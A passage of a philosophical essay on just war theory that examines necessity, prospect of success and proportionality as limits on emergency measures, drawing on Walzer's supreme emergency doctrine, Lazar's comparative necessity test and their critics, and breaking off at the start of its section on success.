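# Necessity and Prospect of Success as Limits on Emergency Measures

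## The two conditions and the doctrine of supreme emergency

Just war theory is a tradition of argument about when a state may go to war and what it may do once it is fighting. Most writers in the tradition treat noncombatant immunity as central to the conduct of war. This rule forbids soldiers to deliberately attack people who take no part in the fighting. Just war theorists disagree about whether any danger is great enough to justify breaking it. Those who think some dangers are great enough still ask whether breaking the rule is necessary to meet the danger and likely enough to work.

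A minister or a general may cite an emergency to justify something that a moral rule ordinarily forbids, such as bombing a city, or dropping the safety constraints on AI systems in order to build them before a rival does. They must show that the danger is real and terrible. But a terrible danger is a reason to act, not necessarily to take the proposed measure, which might be useless or only slightly more effective than a milder one.

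### Necessity, success and proportionality

Philosophers usually divide the just war criteria into two sets. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war. It requires a just cause, a right intention and a legitimate authority. It also includes criteria about consequences, and Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* lists last resort, likelihood of success and proportionality among the traditional ones. *Jus in bello* covers conduct during war and includes noncombatant immunity. A state must normally satisfy both sets, so an army resisting an invasion still may not massacre the invader's civilians.

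The necessity condition permits a harmful measure only if no less harmful option would counter the threat well enough. A police officer who can stop a burglar by locking a door may not shoot him. In decisions about whether to go to war, this condition is called last resort. The less harmful option need not be quite as effective as the more harmful one. It is hard to say how much effectiveness one must give up to spare innocent people, a question the philosopher Seth Lazar has analysed in detail.

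The prospect-of-success condition requires a harmful measure to have a reasonable chance of achieving the aim that is supposed to justify it. For example, a general may not flood an inhabited valley to stop an army that can march around it. Theorists traditionally list this as a condition on starting a war, but the reason behind it, that one should not inflict harm for nothing, applies equally to a single act within a war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) applies it in this way to reprisals, which are limited acts of force in response to an enemy's wrongdoing. He thinks a state should not attempt a reprisal that is certain to fail, but may resort to one that has "some substantial chance of success".

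Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive compared with the harm averted. A farmer may not burn down a barn with a thief asleep inside to save a basket of apples, even if the fire would certainly save them and nothing else would. Burning the barn would be necessary and effective but still plainly wrong, so proportionality has to be a separate requirement.

These conditions are evidence-relative, so whether a decision meets them depends on what a reasonable person could have believed at the time, not on how things turned out. A leader who acts on careful advice may have met them even if the advice was mistaken, but a leader who guesses wildly has not met them even if the guess turns out to be right.

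### Walzer's two criteria

Walzer gives the best-known account of when an emergency justifies breaking the rules of war. *Walzer and War* (Parsons and Wilson, 2020) credits him with reviving just war theory almost single-handedly at a time when American policy-makers had largely given up on it.

Walzer describes four ways of handling a conflict between winning a just war and fighting it by the rules: discard the rules; loosen them by degrees as the cause becomes more just, which he calls the sliding scale; keep them whatever happens; or keep them until catastrophe is imminent and then override them. He defends the last of these, which he sums up in the maxim "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". He objects to the sliding scale because soldiers who believe in their cause, as nearly all do, can use it to wear away other people's rights. On his own view, the victims' rights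 remain in full force even when a leader overrides them, so the leader commits a real wrong and has to bear the guilt, even if he was right to act.

Walzer takes the name "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and gives it two criteria. The danger must be imminent, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Both are required. The loss of a border province may be imminent, but it is not a danger of that kind. A monstrous regime that might threaten its neighbours in a generation is such a danger, but it is not imminent and leaves time for other responses.

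Walzer thinks people at war tend to judge an emergency only by how close the danger is, since they can rarely agree about how serious it is. He calls the result the back-to-the-wall argument, which holds that any means are permitted once ordinary means of resistance have run out. His example is a 1932 statement by Stanley Baldwin, three times British prime minister. Baldwin doubted that any treaty against bombing would hold in war, because a man with his back to the wall and facing death will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer rejects this reasoning for both individuals and states. Individuals do not always strike at innocent people to save themselves, and we often say that they have a duty to accept the risk, even the risk of death. A state's back may be to the wall when it faces an indemnity, an embarrassed government, the loss of its independence or the murder of millions of its people.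 Those are different dangers, and we cannot tell from impending defeat alone which one a state faces.

For Walzer, Nazism met the standard of seriousness if anything ever has. He is less sure about a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation. He inclines to think that it would qualify, "though not without hesitation and worry". We do not normally let an individual kill a bystander to save his own life, and Walzer finds it hard to say why a nation should be allowed to do more. He suggests that the difference might lie in the numbers, since a smaller number would die to save a larger one, but he doubts the implication that big nations have more rights than small ones. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, reports a similar doubt from Daniel Statman, who argues that a theory that counts only consequences cannot explain why most people would justify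 choosing their own community when the survival of one or another is at stake. In the end Walzer falls back on the thought that we can live in a world where people sometimes murder individuals, but that a world where they enslave or massacre whole peoples is unbearable.

Walzer says that even a danger that meets both criteria neither compels nor permits attacks on the innocent while other means of fighting and winning remain available. In an earlier chapter, he applies this principle to a case that Churchill called a supreme emergency. In the first months of the Second World War, Churchill wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore, and the British did so in April 1940. They greatly overestimated what this could achieve, but Walzer does not hold the error against them, because the estimate was honest and Hitler shared it. He objects that the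 Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, the British still trusted their navy, and the government was seeking a quick victory when it was not yet facing defeat. He therefore calls breaking Norway's neutrality "only a piece of expediency", although the enemy was as evil in April 1940 as it was that summer.

### The wager

Walzer's central case is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942, when German armies were winning everywhere. The British turned to area bombing, which was aimed at whole built-up districts rather than particular military or industrial targets. Walzer asks readers to imagine having to decide whether to wager a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi triumph.

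The leader who makes this bet and orders the bombing will certainly do wrong, since he knows that innocent people will die and that he will have killed them. In return, he gets a better chance of preventing a Nazi triumph, a far greater wrong that is uncertain and that other people would commit.

Walzer's necessity condition forbids the wager to a leader who could prevent the Nazi triumph by other means, or who has even "a reasonable chance of another way". This is strict, because an alternative need not be probable to rule out the crime, as long as it has a reasonable chance. Walzer also requires that, before claiming there was no alternative, the leader must have studied the case as closely as he could, taken the best advice and actively looked for other options. The leader's sense of danger must not be hysterical or self-serving.

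He concedes that none of this brings certainty. A leader may wager and win and still have been wrong, since victory might have come without the crime. He writes that "a wager is not an experiment", and no one can fight the war again without the bombing to see whether it was necessary.

Walzer says very little about the odds of success. He asks us to *suppose* that, without the bombing, the probability of Germany's eventual defeat would be "radically reduced", rather than arguing that the bombing was likely to work. He declines to put numbers on the probabilities, partly because he does not know them and partly because he doubts that different figures would change the moral argument unless they were very different. But he does say that the more certain a German victory seemed without a bomber offensive, the more justifiable the offensive was.

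Read alone, that last claim leaves out how much the bombing improves the chance of victory. Suppose that Britain and its allies have a 10 per cent chance of defeating Germany without area bombing, and that bombing raises this to 50 per cent in one case and 11 per cent in another. The outlook without bombing is equally bleak in both cases, so by Walzer's sentence the decision should be equally justifiable in both. Yet in the second case the bombers kill a very large number of civilians for a gain of one percentage point. If *p* is the chance of averting the disaster with the measure and *q* the chance without it, a low *q* means the situation is desperate, but the value of the measure depends on *p* − *q*. Walzer's opening supposition does stipulate a large gap, but a real decision-maker would have to find out whether there is one.

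Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, notes this weakness and complains that Walzer treats the issue very briefly and his critics neglect it altogether. He points out that imminence and horror define the emergency, but attacking civilians is justified only if it would also avert the danger and nothing else would. Walzer answers that in extremity we have to take our chances ("There is no option; the risk otherwise is too great"). Primoratz replies that this gives full weight to the enormity of the threat but too little to the enormity of the means. He argues that leaders must not attack civilians unless they have very strong reasons to believe both that the attacks will work and that nothing else will.

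Primoratz seems to have the better of this exchange, though leaders in a desperate war seldom have very strong reasons to believe anything will work. A government that held itself to his standard would therefore almost never act, and some of the disasters it declined to gamble on preventing would happen. Still, "wager" is an odd word for what Walzer describes, because people who bet usually risk their own money. The leader is risking the lives of civilians who have no say in the bet and gain nothing if it succeeds, and it is hard to see why his desperation should lower the standard of evidence he owes them.

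### Whether there is any such exception

All of this assumes that noncombatant immunity has an exception, which many philosophers deny. Among those who accept one, Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, stays closest to Walzer. He finds the doctrine morally troubling but "tightly cabined" and consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought.

Primoratz keeps the structure of Walzer's doctrine but narrows the range of dangers that count as a supreme emergency. He finds four in Walzer's writings: a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism in which whole peoples perish or live as slaves, the extermination or enslavement of a single nation, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. He cannot make sense of the first, since people went on reasoning morally even in the Nazi and Soviet camps. He finds the last ambiguous, and if it means only the loss of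 political independence, it comes nowhere near justifying the slaughter of civilians. Enslavement is appalling, but the enslaved can hope for freedom, while extermination is irreversible. He therefore reserves the term "moral disaster" for extermination and for the ethnic cleansing of an entire people from its land, which Walzer never mentions. On this view, deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong", and the British bombing of German cities was never justified, even in its first phase.

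Brian Orend, as Primoratz reports him, instead sees a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every option is wrong. On his view, leaders who kill civilians to save their people are not justified, but we may excuse them, as we might excuse a man who grabs a bystander as a shield in mortal terror. Primoratz objects that governments make such decisions in committees, with papers, advisers and time to weigh the alternatives, rather than in mortal terror. That seems right, and leaders who have time to ask whether a measure is necessary and likely to work cannot use panic as an excuse for failing to ask.

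Those who want the rule to have no exceptions object for different reasons. In Primoratz's summary, Coady (2004) asks in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* why states should have a licence that other groups lack. Walzer condemned terrorism by insurgents while excusing a state's terror bombing. If the survival of a community is what matters, a stateless people can invoke it too, and Coady wonders why a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend could not. But an exception open to everybody is no longer rare, and its rarity was much of what made it tolerable. Coady concludes that it is better to condemn all such attacks outright. Walzer later allowed that terrorism by a non-state group might be justified against a threat of genocide, though he thought no recent terrorists had faced one. Primoratz agrees with Coady about the bias towards states but does not think abolishing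 the exception is the remedy, since one can extend it to threatened peoples without extending it to companies.

Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, makes a related charge of inconsistency. Walzer condemns terrorism categorically, and the early British raids fit the definition of terrorism, so he cannot keep both the condemnation and the exception. In earlier work, which Primoratz discusses, Nathanson also argued that the doctrine gives poor guidance. If "supreme emergency" means a threat to everything decent in our lives, then almost any frightened population will believe it faces one. Many Americans felt that way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the attackers' supporters probably felt the same about American power. If it means the extermination or enslavement of a nation, then Britain was not in one in 1940. Primoratz accepts this last point and gives up the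 example. To the worry that one exception will breed others, he replies that such arguments weaken as the consequences of keeping the rule get worse, and that it would be strange to offer them to a people facing extermination.

Bellamy (2004) raises four objections to the exception. He argues that it contradicts Walzer's own theory of rights and weakens the most widely accepted rule in the law of war. He also argues that Britain's choice was never simply between bombing cities and losing, and that killing civilians is bad strategy because firepower used on cities is not used on the enemy's army. Unlike the first two objections, the last two are reasons to think that deliberate attacks on civilians are never necessary and do not work, so that the exception, even if it exists, never applies. They do not show that an exception would be wrong in principle. Bellamy may be right about the cases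 he discusses, but his claim that there are *always* better alternatives also covers every future emergency, and evidence about past wars cannot establish that.

Another of his arguments concerns the prospect of success. A government might bomb cities in a supreme emergency and still lose. Since we can judge the usefulness of the decision only afterwards, he says, the doctrine cannot guide leaders at the time. This would be a serious difficulty if the test were about outcomes, but an evidence-relative test avoids it because leaders can ask beforehand what their evidence supports, as they must for every other decision in a war.

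Bellamy's proposal is more permissive than his defence of the rule might suggest. In a supreme emergency, he would let an army accept nearly any amount of foreseen civilian death, so long as it aims at important military targets and the deaths are not its means to victory. For example, pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire and drop more bombs to make up for the lost accuracy. He thinks that fewer civilians would probably die this way, but admits that he cannot prove it. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu challenges the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths on which this proposal rests. Neu argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something that they foresee will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. Someone who agrees with Neu will want to ask whether many acts of war besides area bombing are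 necessary and likely to succeed.

The critics may also have mistaken what kind of claim Walzer was making. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, reads him as "thinking aloud" about what happens and what ought to happen when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints on fighting are no longer viable. On this reading, he was not proposing a new clause for the laws of war. That fits the hesitant tone of his chapter and answers part of Bellamy's legal objection, since one can keep an absolute prohibition in law and still wonder what a decent leader would do in such an extreme case. Henry Shue, whose essay Parsons and Wilson summarise, gives a reason to keep the written rule simple. People at war act under great strain with poor information, so a rule with no exceptions may be the only one they can follow, even if a subtler rule seems better in theory.

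The necessity and prospect-of-success conditions cannot settle this dispute. They limit the exception for people who accept it, but they do not show that it exists. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill civilians deliberately will reject a measure even if it meets both conditions. But if a proposed measure is unnecessary or hopeless, Walzer, Primoratz and Coady can all agree that it is wrong without first settling who is right about the exception. The conditions also apply outside supreme emergencies. Coleman (2015) argues in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* that the rules for justifying widespread violations of rights are already well understood, and that a supreme emergency is just one important case for applying them.

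### The order of the tests

For anyone who has to judge an actual proposal, the order in which the questions come makes a difference.

1. State the measure and the threat. "Bombing Germany" covers a raid on an oil refinery and a raid on workers' housing, and only the raid on housing needs an exception to noncombatant immunity. The threat needs the same precision: what will happen if everyone keeps to the rule, how bad it would be and how soon it would come. Walzer's two criteria belong at this stage, and many claims of emergency will go no further.

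2. Test necessity. List the other options, including the option of keeping the rule and waiting, and ask of each whether it would do well enough. This comes before the question of success because it supplies the comparison. Nobody can say how much a measure would help without some idea of what would happen if one did something else.

3. Test success. Ask how far the measure improves the chance of averting the threat named at the start, and not some lesser aim that has slipped into its place, such as revenge or a lift in morale at home. Proportionality can then be judged too, since the good to set against the harm depends on these odds.

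4. Test again as the facts change. Walzer thinks that the case for bombing German cities lapsed by the summer of 1942, when the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other ways of winning, but the raids went on until 1945. A leader who breaks a rule because of an emergency therefore needs to decide at the outset who will keep checking whether the emergency is still there, and what finding would make the measure stop.

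## How to test whether a measure is necessary

A measure is necessary if no less harmful option would work well enough against the threat. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "well enough", because the options seldom work equally well. A judge therefore needs a way to decide when a milder but less reliable option rules out a harsher one. Lazar (2012) develops one in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. He starts with one person defending himself against an attacker, corrects the faults in the obvious definition of necessity one by one, and then applies the result to war.

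### From the simple definition to a comparison of options

On the simple definition, a harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less. If he can save his life by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg, he must break her leg. This works as long as both options are equally likely to succeed. But suppose he can shoot her dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance. Disarming her can avert the threat and is less harmful, so the simple definition requires him to try it and accept an even chance of dying. It would require this even if the chance of success were 0.1, which gives almost no weight to his life.

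One repair is to set a threshold chance of success and require the defender to take the least harmful option that meets it. The threshold then has to be justified, and Lazar tries to derive it from proportionality. On this view, the defender may seek the best chance of survival he can get without doing disproportionate harm, and he must avoid only harm he could have spared his attacker while keeping an equal or better chance. If disarming the attacker has a 0.5 chance of success and shooting has a 0.9 chance, he may shoot, which seems right. But he may still shoot if disarming has a 0.85 chance, because nothing milder gives him 0.9. He would then kill someone he could probably have stopped with a broken rib, to improve his own chance by five percentage points. Changing "equal or better" to "similar or better" solves this case, but the same problem recurs at whatever point two chances stop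 counting as similar.

Lazar finds this fault in the law of war. Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders who can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar imagines a commander who has to kill twenty elite enemy fighters hiding in an apartment block with fifty civilians. Artillery is much more likely to succeed but would probably kill many of the civilians. Snipers would put no civilians at risk, but a few fighters would escape. The two advantages are therefore not "similar", and the article lets the commander use artillery as long as the civilian deaths are proportionate. Lazar thinks the option of using snipers should rule out artillery.

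His final definition has no threshold. The judge compares the proposed measure with each less harmful option and asks whether the extra harm the measure would avert justifies the extra harm it risks. If the answer is no for any of them, the measure is unnecessary. The harm averted includes the defender's injuries as well as his risk of death. If disarming the attacker were as reliable as shooting her but would cost the defender a broken arm, he would have to ask whether saving his arm justifies killing her.

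Lazar represents each option as a pair of numbers, [harm inflicted, harm averted], both adjusted for probability and moral importance. He compares [10, 10] with [11, 10], and [10, 10] with [15, 14]. The table adds two more comparisons.

| Milder option | Harsher option | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted | Is the harsher option necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 10] | [11, 10] | 1 | 0 | No |
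| [10, 10] | [15, 14] | 5 | 4 | No |
| [10, 10] | [15, 16] | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| [10, 18] | [15, 20] | 5 | 2 | No |

Choosing [11, 10] over [10, 10] inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more, so even the simple definition forbids it. The option [15, 14] is harder to judge because it averts more harm than [10, 10]. But it inflicts five more units to avert four more, and Lazar regards the extra unit as superfluous in the same way as the extra unit in [11, 10]. The option [15, 20] averts more harm than it inflicts, so it seems justified compared with doing nothing, but it is unnecessary if [10, 18] is available.

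The same method works for the shooting case once someone supplies the weights. Suppose the defender's death counts as 100, and the risk to his attacker counts as 30 if he shoots and 1 if he disarms her. Shooting then inflicts 30 units and averts 90, while disarming, at a 0.5 chance of success, inflicts 1 and averts 50. Shooting inflicts 29 more units but averts 40 more, so he may shoot. If disarming has a 0.85 chance, it averts 85 units, and shooting inflicts 29 more to avert only 5 more, so he may not shoot. With these weights, shooting stops being necessary once the chance of disarming her exceeds 0.61. A judge who cared more about the attacker's life would set a lower threshold. Lazar uses numbers only as illustrations, since nobody has such precision in practice, but the example shows that a judge must defend the weights as well as the odds.

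More than one option can pass the test. When disarming has a 0.5 chance of working, shooting and disarming are both necessary in this sense, because neither inflicts superfluous harm compared with any milder option. A defender who would rather not kill may therefore take the less reliable option.

### Whose harm counts, and for how much

In these figures, the judge must weight harm morally, counting an attacker's injuries for less and a bystander's for more. Lazar imagines a defender who can stop his attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg, though the leg shot might also hit a bystander. He should aim for the arm. Now suppose the arm wound would be worse than the leg wound and the bystander's injury combined. If all harm counted equally, he would have to aim for the leg. Lazar thinks this is clearly wrong, because the bystander has nothing to do with the attack.

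The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) makes the same point with a victim who can escape death in two ways. He can push his attacker off a ledge, which would break the attacker's leg, or jump off himself and break his own arm. The broken leg is the worse injury, so if the victim may still push, it must be because harm to the attacker counts for less than harm to the victim.

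In war the weights are harder to agree on. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, observes that on standard military views an army may kill a hundred or even a thousand enemy soldiers to save one of its own. He explains this by comparing soldiers to boxers, who agree to let each other do in the ring what would be assault outside it. The comparison suits volunteers better than conscripts, and Hurka describes one view on which conscripts' deaths count for just as little and another on which they count for more. People also disagree about troops who retreat into a city. Some think the attacker may give less weight to the civilians who then die in the fighting, because the enemy put them in danger. Others think the attacker must give those deaths full weight, even though the enemy created the danger. Hurka does not think abstract principles settle the matter, so two honest judges with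 the same facts may disagree about whether an attack was necessary.

Hurka also limits which benefits can count in favor of a war. A war may end a recession, or please soldiers who are bored with training, but neither benefit helps to justify it. Damage to the world's economy, however, does count against a war. People who propose a harmful measure therefore cannot strengthen their case by adding up every incidental gain.

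### What the judge could have known

Lazar illustrates the evidence-relative standard with a defender who shoots his attacker dead, not knowing that a button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. Nobody could have expected him to know about the button. The killing was necessary given his evidence, though not given all the facts, and Lazar thinks necessity given the evidence is what matters for justifying self-defence. If necessity were judged by all the facts, almost no killing would be necessary, because a shot in exactly the right place would disable nearly any attacker without killing her.

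In another of Lazar's cases, a defender could stop an attacker with a single shot but instead throws a grenade at her while she is standing next to a bystander. By luck, nobody dies and the bystander is unhurt. The grenade was still unnecessary because, on the evidence available at the time, it was far more dangerous than the shot.

Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available. This matters more for governments than for people under attack, who may have seconds to decide, because a cabinet can commission a study. If ministers could disregard every alternative they had failed to look for, they would have a reason not to look. Walzer's demand that leaders take the best advice and look for alternatives addresses this problem. The judge should ask what a reasonable search would have found.

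Doubt about the threat makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the defender with the gun thinks there is only an even chance that the woman is attacking him. The harm he can expect to avert falls by half, so the advantage of shooting over disarming her drops from 40 units to 20, which is less than the extra 29 units of harm he inflicts. Her life should also count for more, since she may have done nothing to lose her protection. In an extreme case, Lazar says, doubt can rule out all force and leave only surrender or nonviolent means, even if these will probably fail.

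When a danger is uncertain, defenders of emergency measures must discount it, and they must give full weight to the people who will suffer from the measures if the danger turns out not to exist. Defenders often argue instead that the uncertainty is a reason not to take chances. They have a point when the danger is enormous, since a very large harm discounted by half is still very large.

### Whose options count

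In a case Lazar calls Multiple Threats, three people each face a separate attacker. Each of them, acting alone, can survive only by killing his attacker. Together, they could subdue all three attackers, with serious injuries but no deaths. Each killing may be necessary if we judge the defenders separately, since none of them can carry out the joint plan alone. But if we judge them as a group, the killings are unnecessary, because the group could have saved itself without killing anyone.

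Lazar applies the group standard to people who act together, especially bodies with a settled way of making decisions, such as states and armies. The judge then adds up all the harm the group inflicts and averts, and considers everything its members could do, jointly or separately. So a minister cannot call a measure necessary just because his own department had no alternative, if the government had one. Lazar leaves open whether the knowledge that counts is that of the best-informed member, the average member, or all the members combined.

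*Necessity and Other-Defence* extends the idea to agents who do not form a group. Suppose one person can stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and another can stop it by inflicting three. If only the first person's options counted, he could inflict five. The paper argues that, other things being equal, the attacker should suffer only three, because defensive harm is meant to stop a threat and it does not matter for that purpose who stops it. The same question arises when one country could use force against a rogue state and another could use diplomatic pressure. The paper adds that a victim who cannot know whether help will come may act on what he reasonably believes. An ally's milder option should therefore count for more when there is better evidence that the ally would use it.

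The group standard also helps with a problem about ordinary soldiers. The death of one enemy soldier usually adds little to the chance of victory, and soldiers are often unsure whether their own side's cause is just. Lazar concludes that if we held each soldier to the standard for individual self-defence, very little killing in war would meet it. Statman, in *Can wars be fought justly?* (2011), likewise argues that most fighting would be unjust if every killing had to be necessary. He suggests avoiding this conclusion by adopting a contractualist view, which bases the rules of war on what the parties could accept and is more permissive about killing combatants. Lazar applies the necessity test to whoever plans the campaign. The test should also apply to the planners of an emergency measure such as the bombing of cities, since the crews do not choose the policy.

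### Proportionality and last resort

A judge tests whether a measure is proportionate by comparing it with doing no harm, and whether it is necessary by comparing it with the other options. Hurka gives the example of a war that would kill 10,000 civilians but remove a dictator who would otherwise kill 100,000. It would save 90,000 lives overall, so it may well be proportionate. If the dictator would leave in return for safe exile, the war would be just as proportionate but no longer necessary.

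Hurka calls necessity a comparative version of proportionality. Whoever applies the test compares the relevant benefits and harms of each alternative, including the harm that may follow if it fails. Failed diplomacy, for example, may give an aggressor time to arm and make the eventual war bloodier. Hurka also argues that, in judging proportionality, a war should be compared only with things the state could permissibly do instead. Otherwise a government could justify a bad war by promising to fight a worse one if it did not get its way.

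Hurka permits a war only when its balance of benefits to harms is better than that of any alternative. Taken literally, this test is too strict because it would forbid some acts of restraint. With the weights used above, shooting the attacker has a net value of 60, while trying to disarm her with a 0.5 chance of success has a net value of 49, so the defender would have to shoot. Lazar avoids this problem by comparing each option only with milder ones.

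On Lazar's definition, a disproportionate harm is also unnecessary whenever the defender could do no harm at all, because the harm must be justified against the milder option of doing nothing. The farmer who burns down his barn with a thief inside to save a basket of apples meets the simple definition but not Lazar's. A harm can be disproportionate but still necessary only when every option is disproportionate. In one of Lazar's cases, the defender is standing on a pressure pad while an attacker is about to break his wrist. If he keeps his foot down, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. He should lift his foot, but a year in hospital is still too much harm to inflict to save a wrist.

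In *In defence of necessity* (2023), Uniacke argues against Uwe Steinhoff's attempt to absorb necessity into proportionality. Her main example is a rescuer who smashes a car window to save children from the heat. He could use a valuable antique war club, or a screwdriver that might not break toughened glass in time. Whether he needs the club depends mainly on which tool will work, while proportionality depends on the value of the children's lives compared with that of the club and the window. If he also has a house brick that would work just as well, using the club is proportionate but unnecessary.

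She also cites Dudley and Stephens, an 1884 English case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court rejected the claim that killing him was the lesser evil. On Lazar's definition, the killing was unnecessary because letting the boy live was less harmful and the sailors' survival did not justify the extra harm. It is odd to call the killing unnecessary when the men would otherwise have starved.

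Uniacke asks first what each option would probably achieve, and then whether the difference is worth the extra harm. She is right that mixing these questions can hide which of them a measure has failed, so it is sensible to keep her order. But she makes necessity sound more factual than it is. Even a defender who knows the odds perfectly must still make a moral decision about whether an extra 0.05 chance of survival justifies killing his attacker.

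Her most useful question is "necessary for what?" Hurka's account of the 1991 Gulf War shows that whether a war is necessary can depend on the answer. Before the war, some governments sought a negotiated Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait, which would probably have meant concessions to Iraq, perhaps over disputed islands. If the only aim was to free Kuwait, a settlement might have been enough. But the United States and its closest allies also wanted to deter future aggressors, and concessions would have undermined that aim. Similarly, a government that says it must drop its AI safety constraints has to say whether its aim is to finish first or to prevent a catastrophe.

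In decisions about going to war, necessity is called last resort. The name is misleading if it suggests that a state must try everything else first. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015), quotes Walzer's objection that "we can never reach lastness", because there is always something else to do. A state that had to try everything would also waste time on options it knew to be useless. Aloyo examines three other readings: war must be the only possible way to achieve the just cause, it must come after every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success, or it must come after every reasonable option that would do less harm.

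Aloyo's main objection to last resort is that peaceful options can kill more innocent people than war does. Sanctions might do so directly, or they might fail while the enemy uses the delay to arm. He thinks that only a reading of last resort that takes account of harm avoids this objection, and that this reading repeats what proportionality already requires, so he would drop last resort. He is right that peaceful options are not always less harmful. But a judge who follows Lazar ranks options by the harm they risk, not by whether they are violent, so lethal sanctions would get no preference. A judge who asked only whether a war was proportionate to the wrong it opposed could approve it without considering the alternatives. Aloyo's own proposal, to permit only policies likely to inflict the fewest severe harms on innocent people, still requires comparing the alternatives.

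### When the people harmed are innocent

In self-defence, the person harmed has usually lost some of her protection by attacking, and philosophers call her *liable* to the harm. Uninvolved people have lost none of this protection, so anyone who justifies harming them has to argue that it is the lesser evil. The usual example is a runaway trolley heading towards five people, which a bystander can divert onto a track where it will kill one workman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the workman keeps his right not to be killed even if diverting the trolley is justified. The good achieved must therefore be much greater than the harm, and many people think the victims of such choices are owed compensation.

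How much greater is disputed. Hurka says that moral theories of this kind, if they allow killing an innocent person at all, allow it only to save perhaps a hundred or a thousand others. He thinks many just war theorists would forbid a state to deliberately kill 10,000 foreign citizens to save 100,000 of its own from terrorists.

Harm defended as the lesser evil must still be necessary. Uniacke points out that the bystander may not divert the trolley if he could pull an emergency brake instead. Lazar thinks harm to an innocent person probably has to satisfy his definition of necessity before it can be the lesser evil. He expects this to happen only when the harm is very slight and the danger very serious.

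Because harm to innocent people carries extra weight, a harmless alternative can make a measure unnecessary even if the alternative is much less likely to work. Suppose that a threat would kill 100,000 people, and that a measure with a 60 per cent chance of averting it would involve deliberately killing 500 uninvolved people. If each of those deaths counts as 100, the low end of Hurka's range, the measure inflicts 50,000 units of harm and averts an expected 60,000, so it is better than doing nothing. But if a harmless alternative has a 30 per cent chance of success, the measure averts only 30,000 units more than the alternative, which does not justify inflicting 50,000. On these figures, any harmless alternative with a better than 10 per cent chance would make the measure unnecessary, which helps to explain why Walzer holds that even a reasonable chance of another way forbids killing innocent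 people. If the 500 were attackers whose deaths counted as one half each, the measure would inflict only 250 units, far less than the extra 30,000 it averts, and would pass the test.

When listing the alternatives to a measure, a leader may need to include other ways to achieve an equally great good, as well as other ways to meet the same threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a bystander who has time to divert only one of two trolleys. One is heading for five people and can only be diverted onto a track where it will kill a workman. The other is heading for five different people and can be diverted onto an empty track. Killing the workman is the only way to save the first five, but it still seems wrong, because the bystander could save as many people without killing anyone.

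Hurka limits which alternatives count. The money spent on the Gulf War might have done more good as development aid to Africa, but he does not think that aid was a relevant alternative, because its benefits were of a different kind. *Necessity and Other-Defence* takes a narrower view and compares only ways of pursuing the same defensive aim. The trolley case counts against this narrower view, at least when the people to be harmed are innocent.

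### Applying the test

1. State the aim. Ask what the measure is necessary for, and leave out benefits that could not justify the harm.

2. List the options. Include doing nothing, waiting, a smaller version of the measure, and anything that allies or other parts of the government could do.

3. Estimate what each option would do on the evidence that a reasonable search would produce. Record who would suffer, how badly, and how likely the option is to avert the threat. Allow for the chance that the threat is not real. How good a chance a harmful measure itself needs is a separate question.

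4. Weight the harms, counting harm to uninvolved people most heavily. Say what the weights are, so that others can challenge them.

5. Compare the measure with each less harmful option separately. It must pass every comparison.

6. Change the doubtful estimates and weights within reason and compare again. If a small change reverses the verdict, the case for necessity is weak, and a leader who wants to kill innocent people needs a better one.

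People who want to use a harmful measure often compare it only with doing nothing. In the example of the 500 uninvolved people, the measure beats doing nothing by 10,000 units. Someone who made only that comparison would approve the measure without noticing that a harmless alternative with half the chance of success rules it out.

It is also easy to leave options off the list. Uniacke imagines someone who drives a badly injured person to hospital on an expired licence when a competent licensed driver is available. If we overlook that driver, the choice seems to be between breaking the law and letting the patient suffer. A measure has to pass a comparison with every milder option, so leaving one out can only make the measure look more necessary. The people who favour a measure should therefore not be the only ones to write the list. Uniacke also separates whether force is necessary from whether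 this much force is necessary, and people often present an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

Finally, people call a measure necessary when they mean useful. Lazar notes that soldiers and lawyers ordinarily use "military necessity" to mean military advantage. In the Hostages case at Nuremberg in 1948, the judges said that military necessity permitted any amount and kind of force, within the laws of war, to make the enemy submit with the least loss of time, life and money. A commander can meet that standard without asking whether a slightly slower or more expensive plan would have spared the people he killed.

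## How to test whether a measure is likely enough to work

A measure can be necessary and still almost certain to fail, because the milder options may be hopeless too. The prospect-of-success condition deals with this case. A judge applying it must decide what result would count as success, and then how likely that result must be.

### What counts as success

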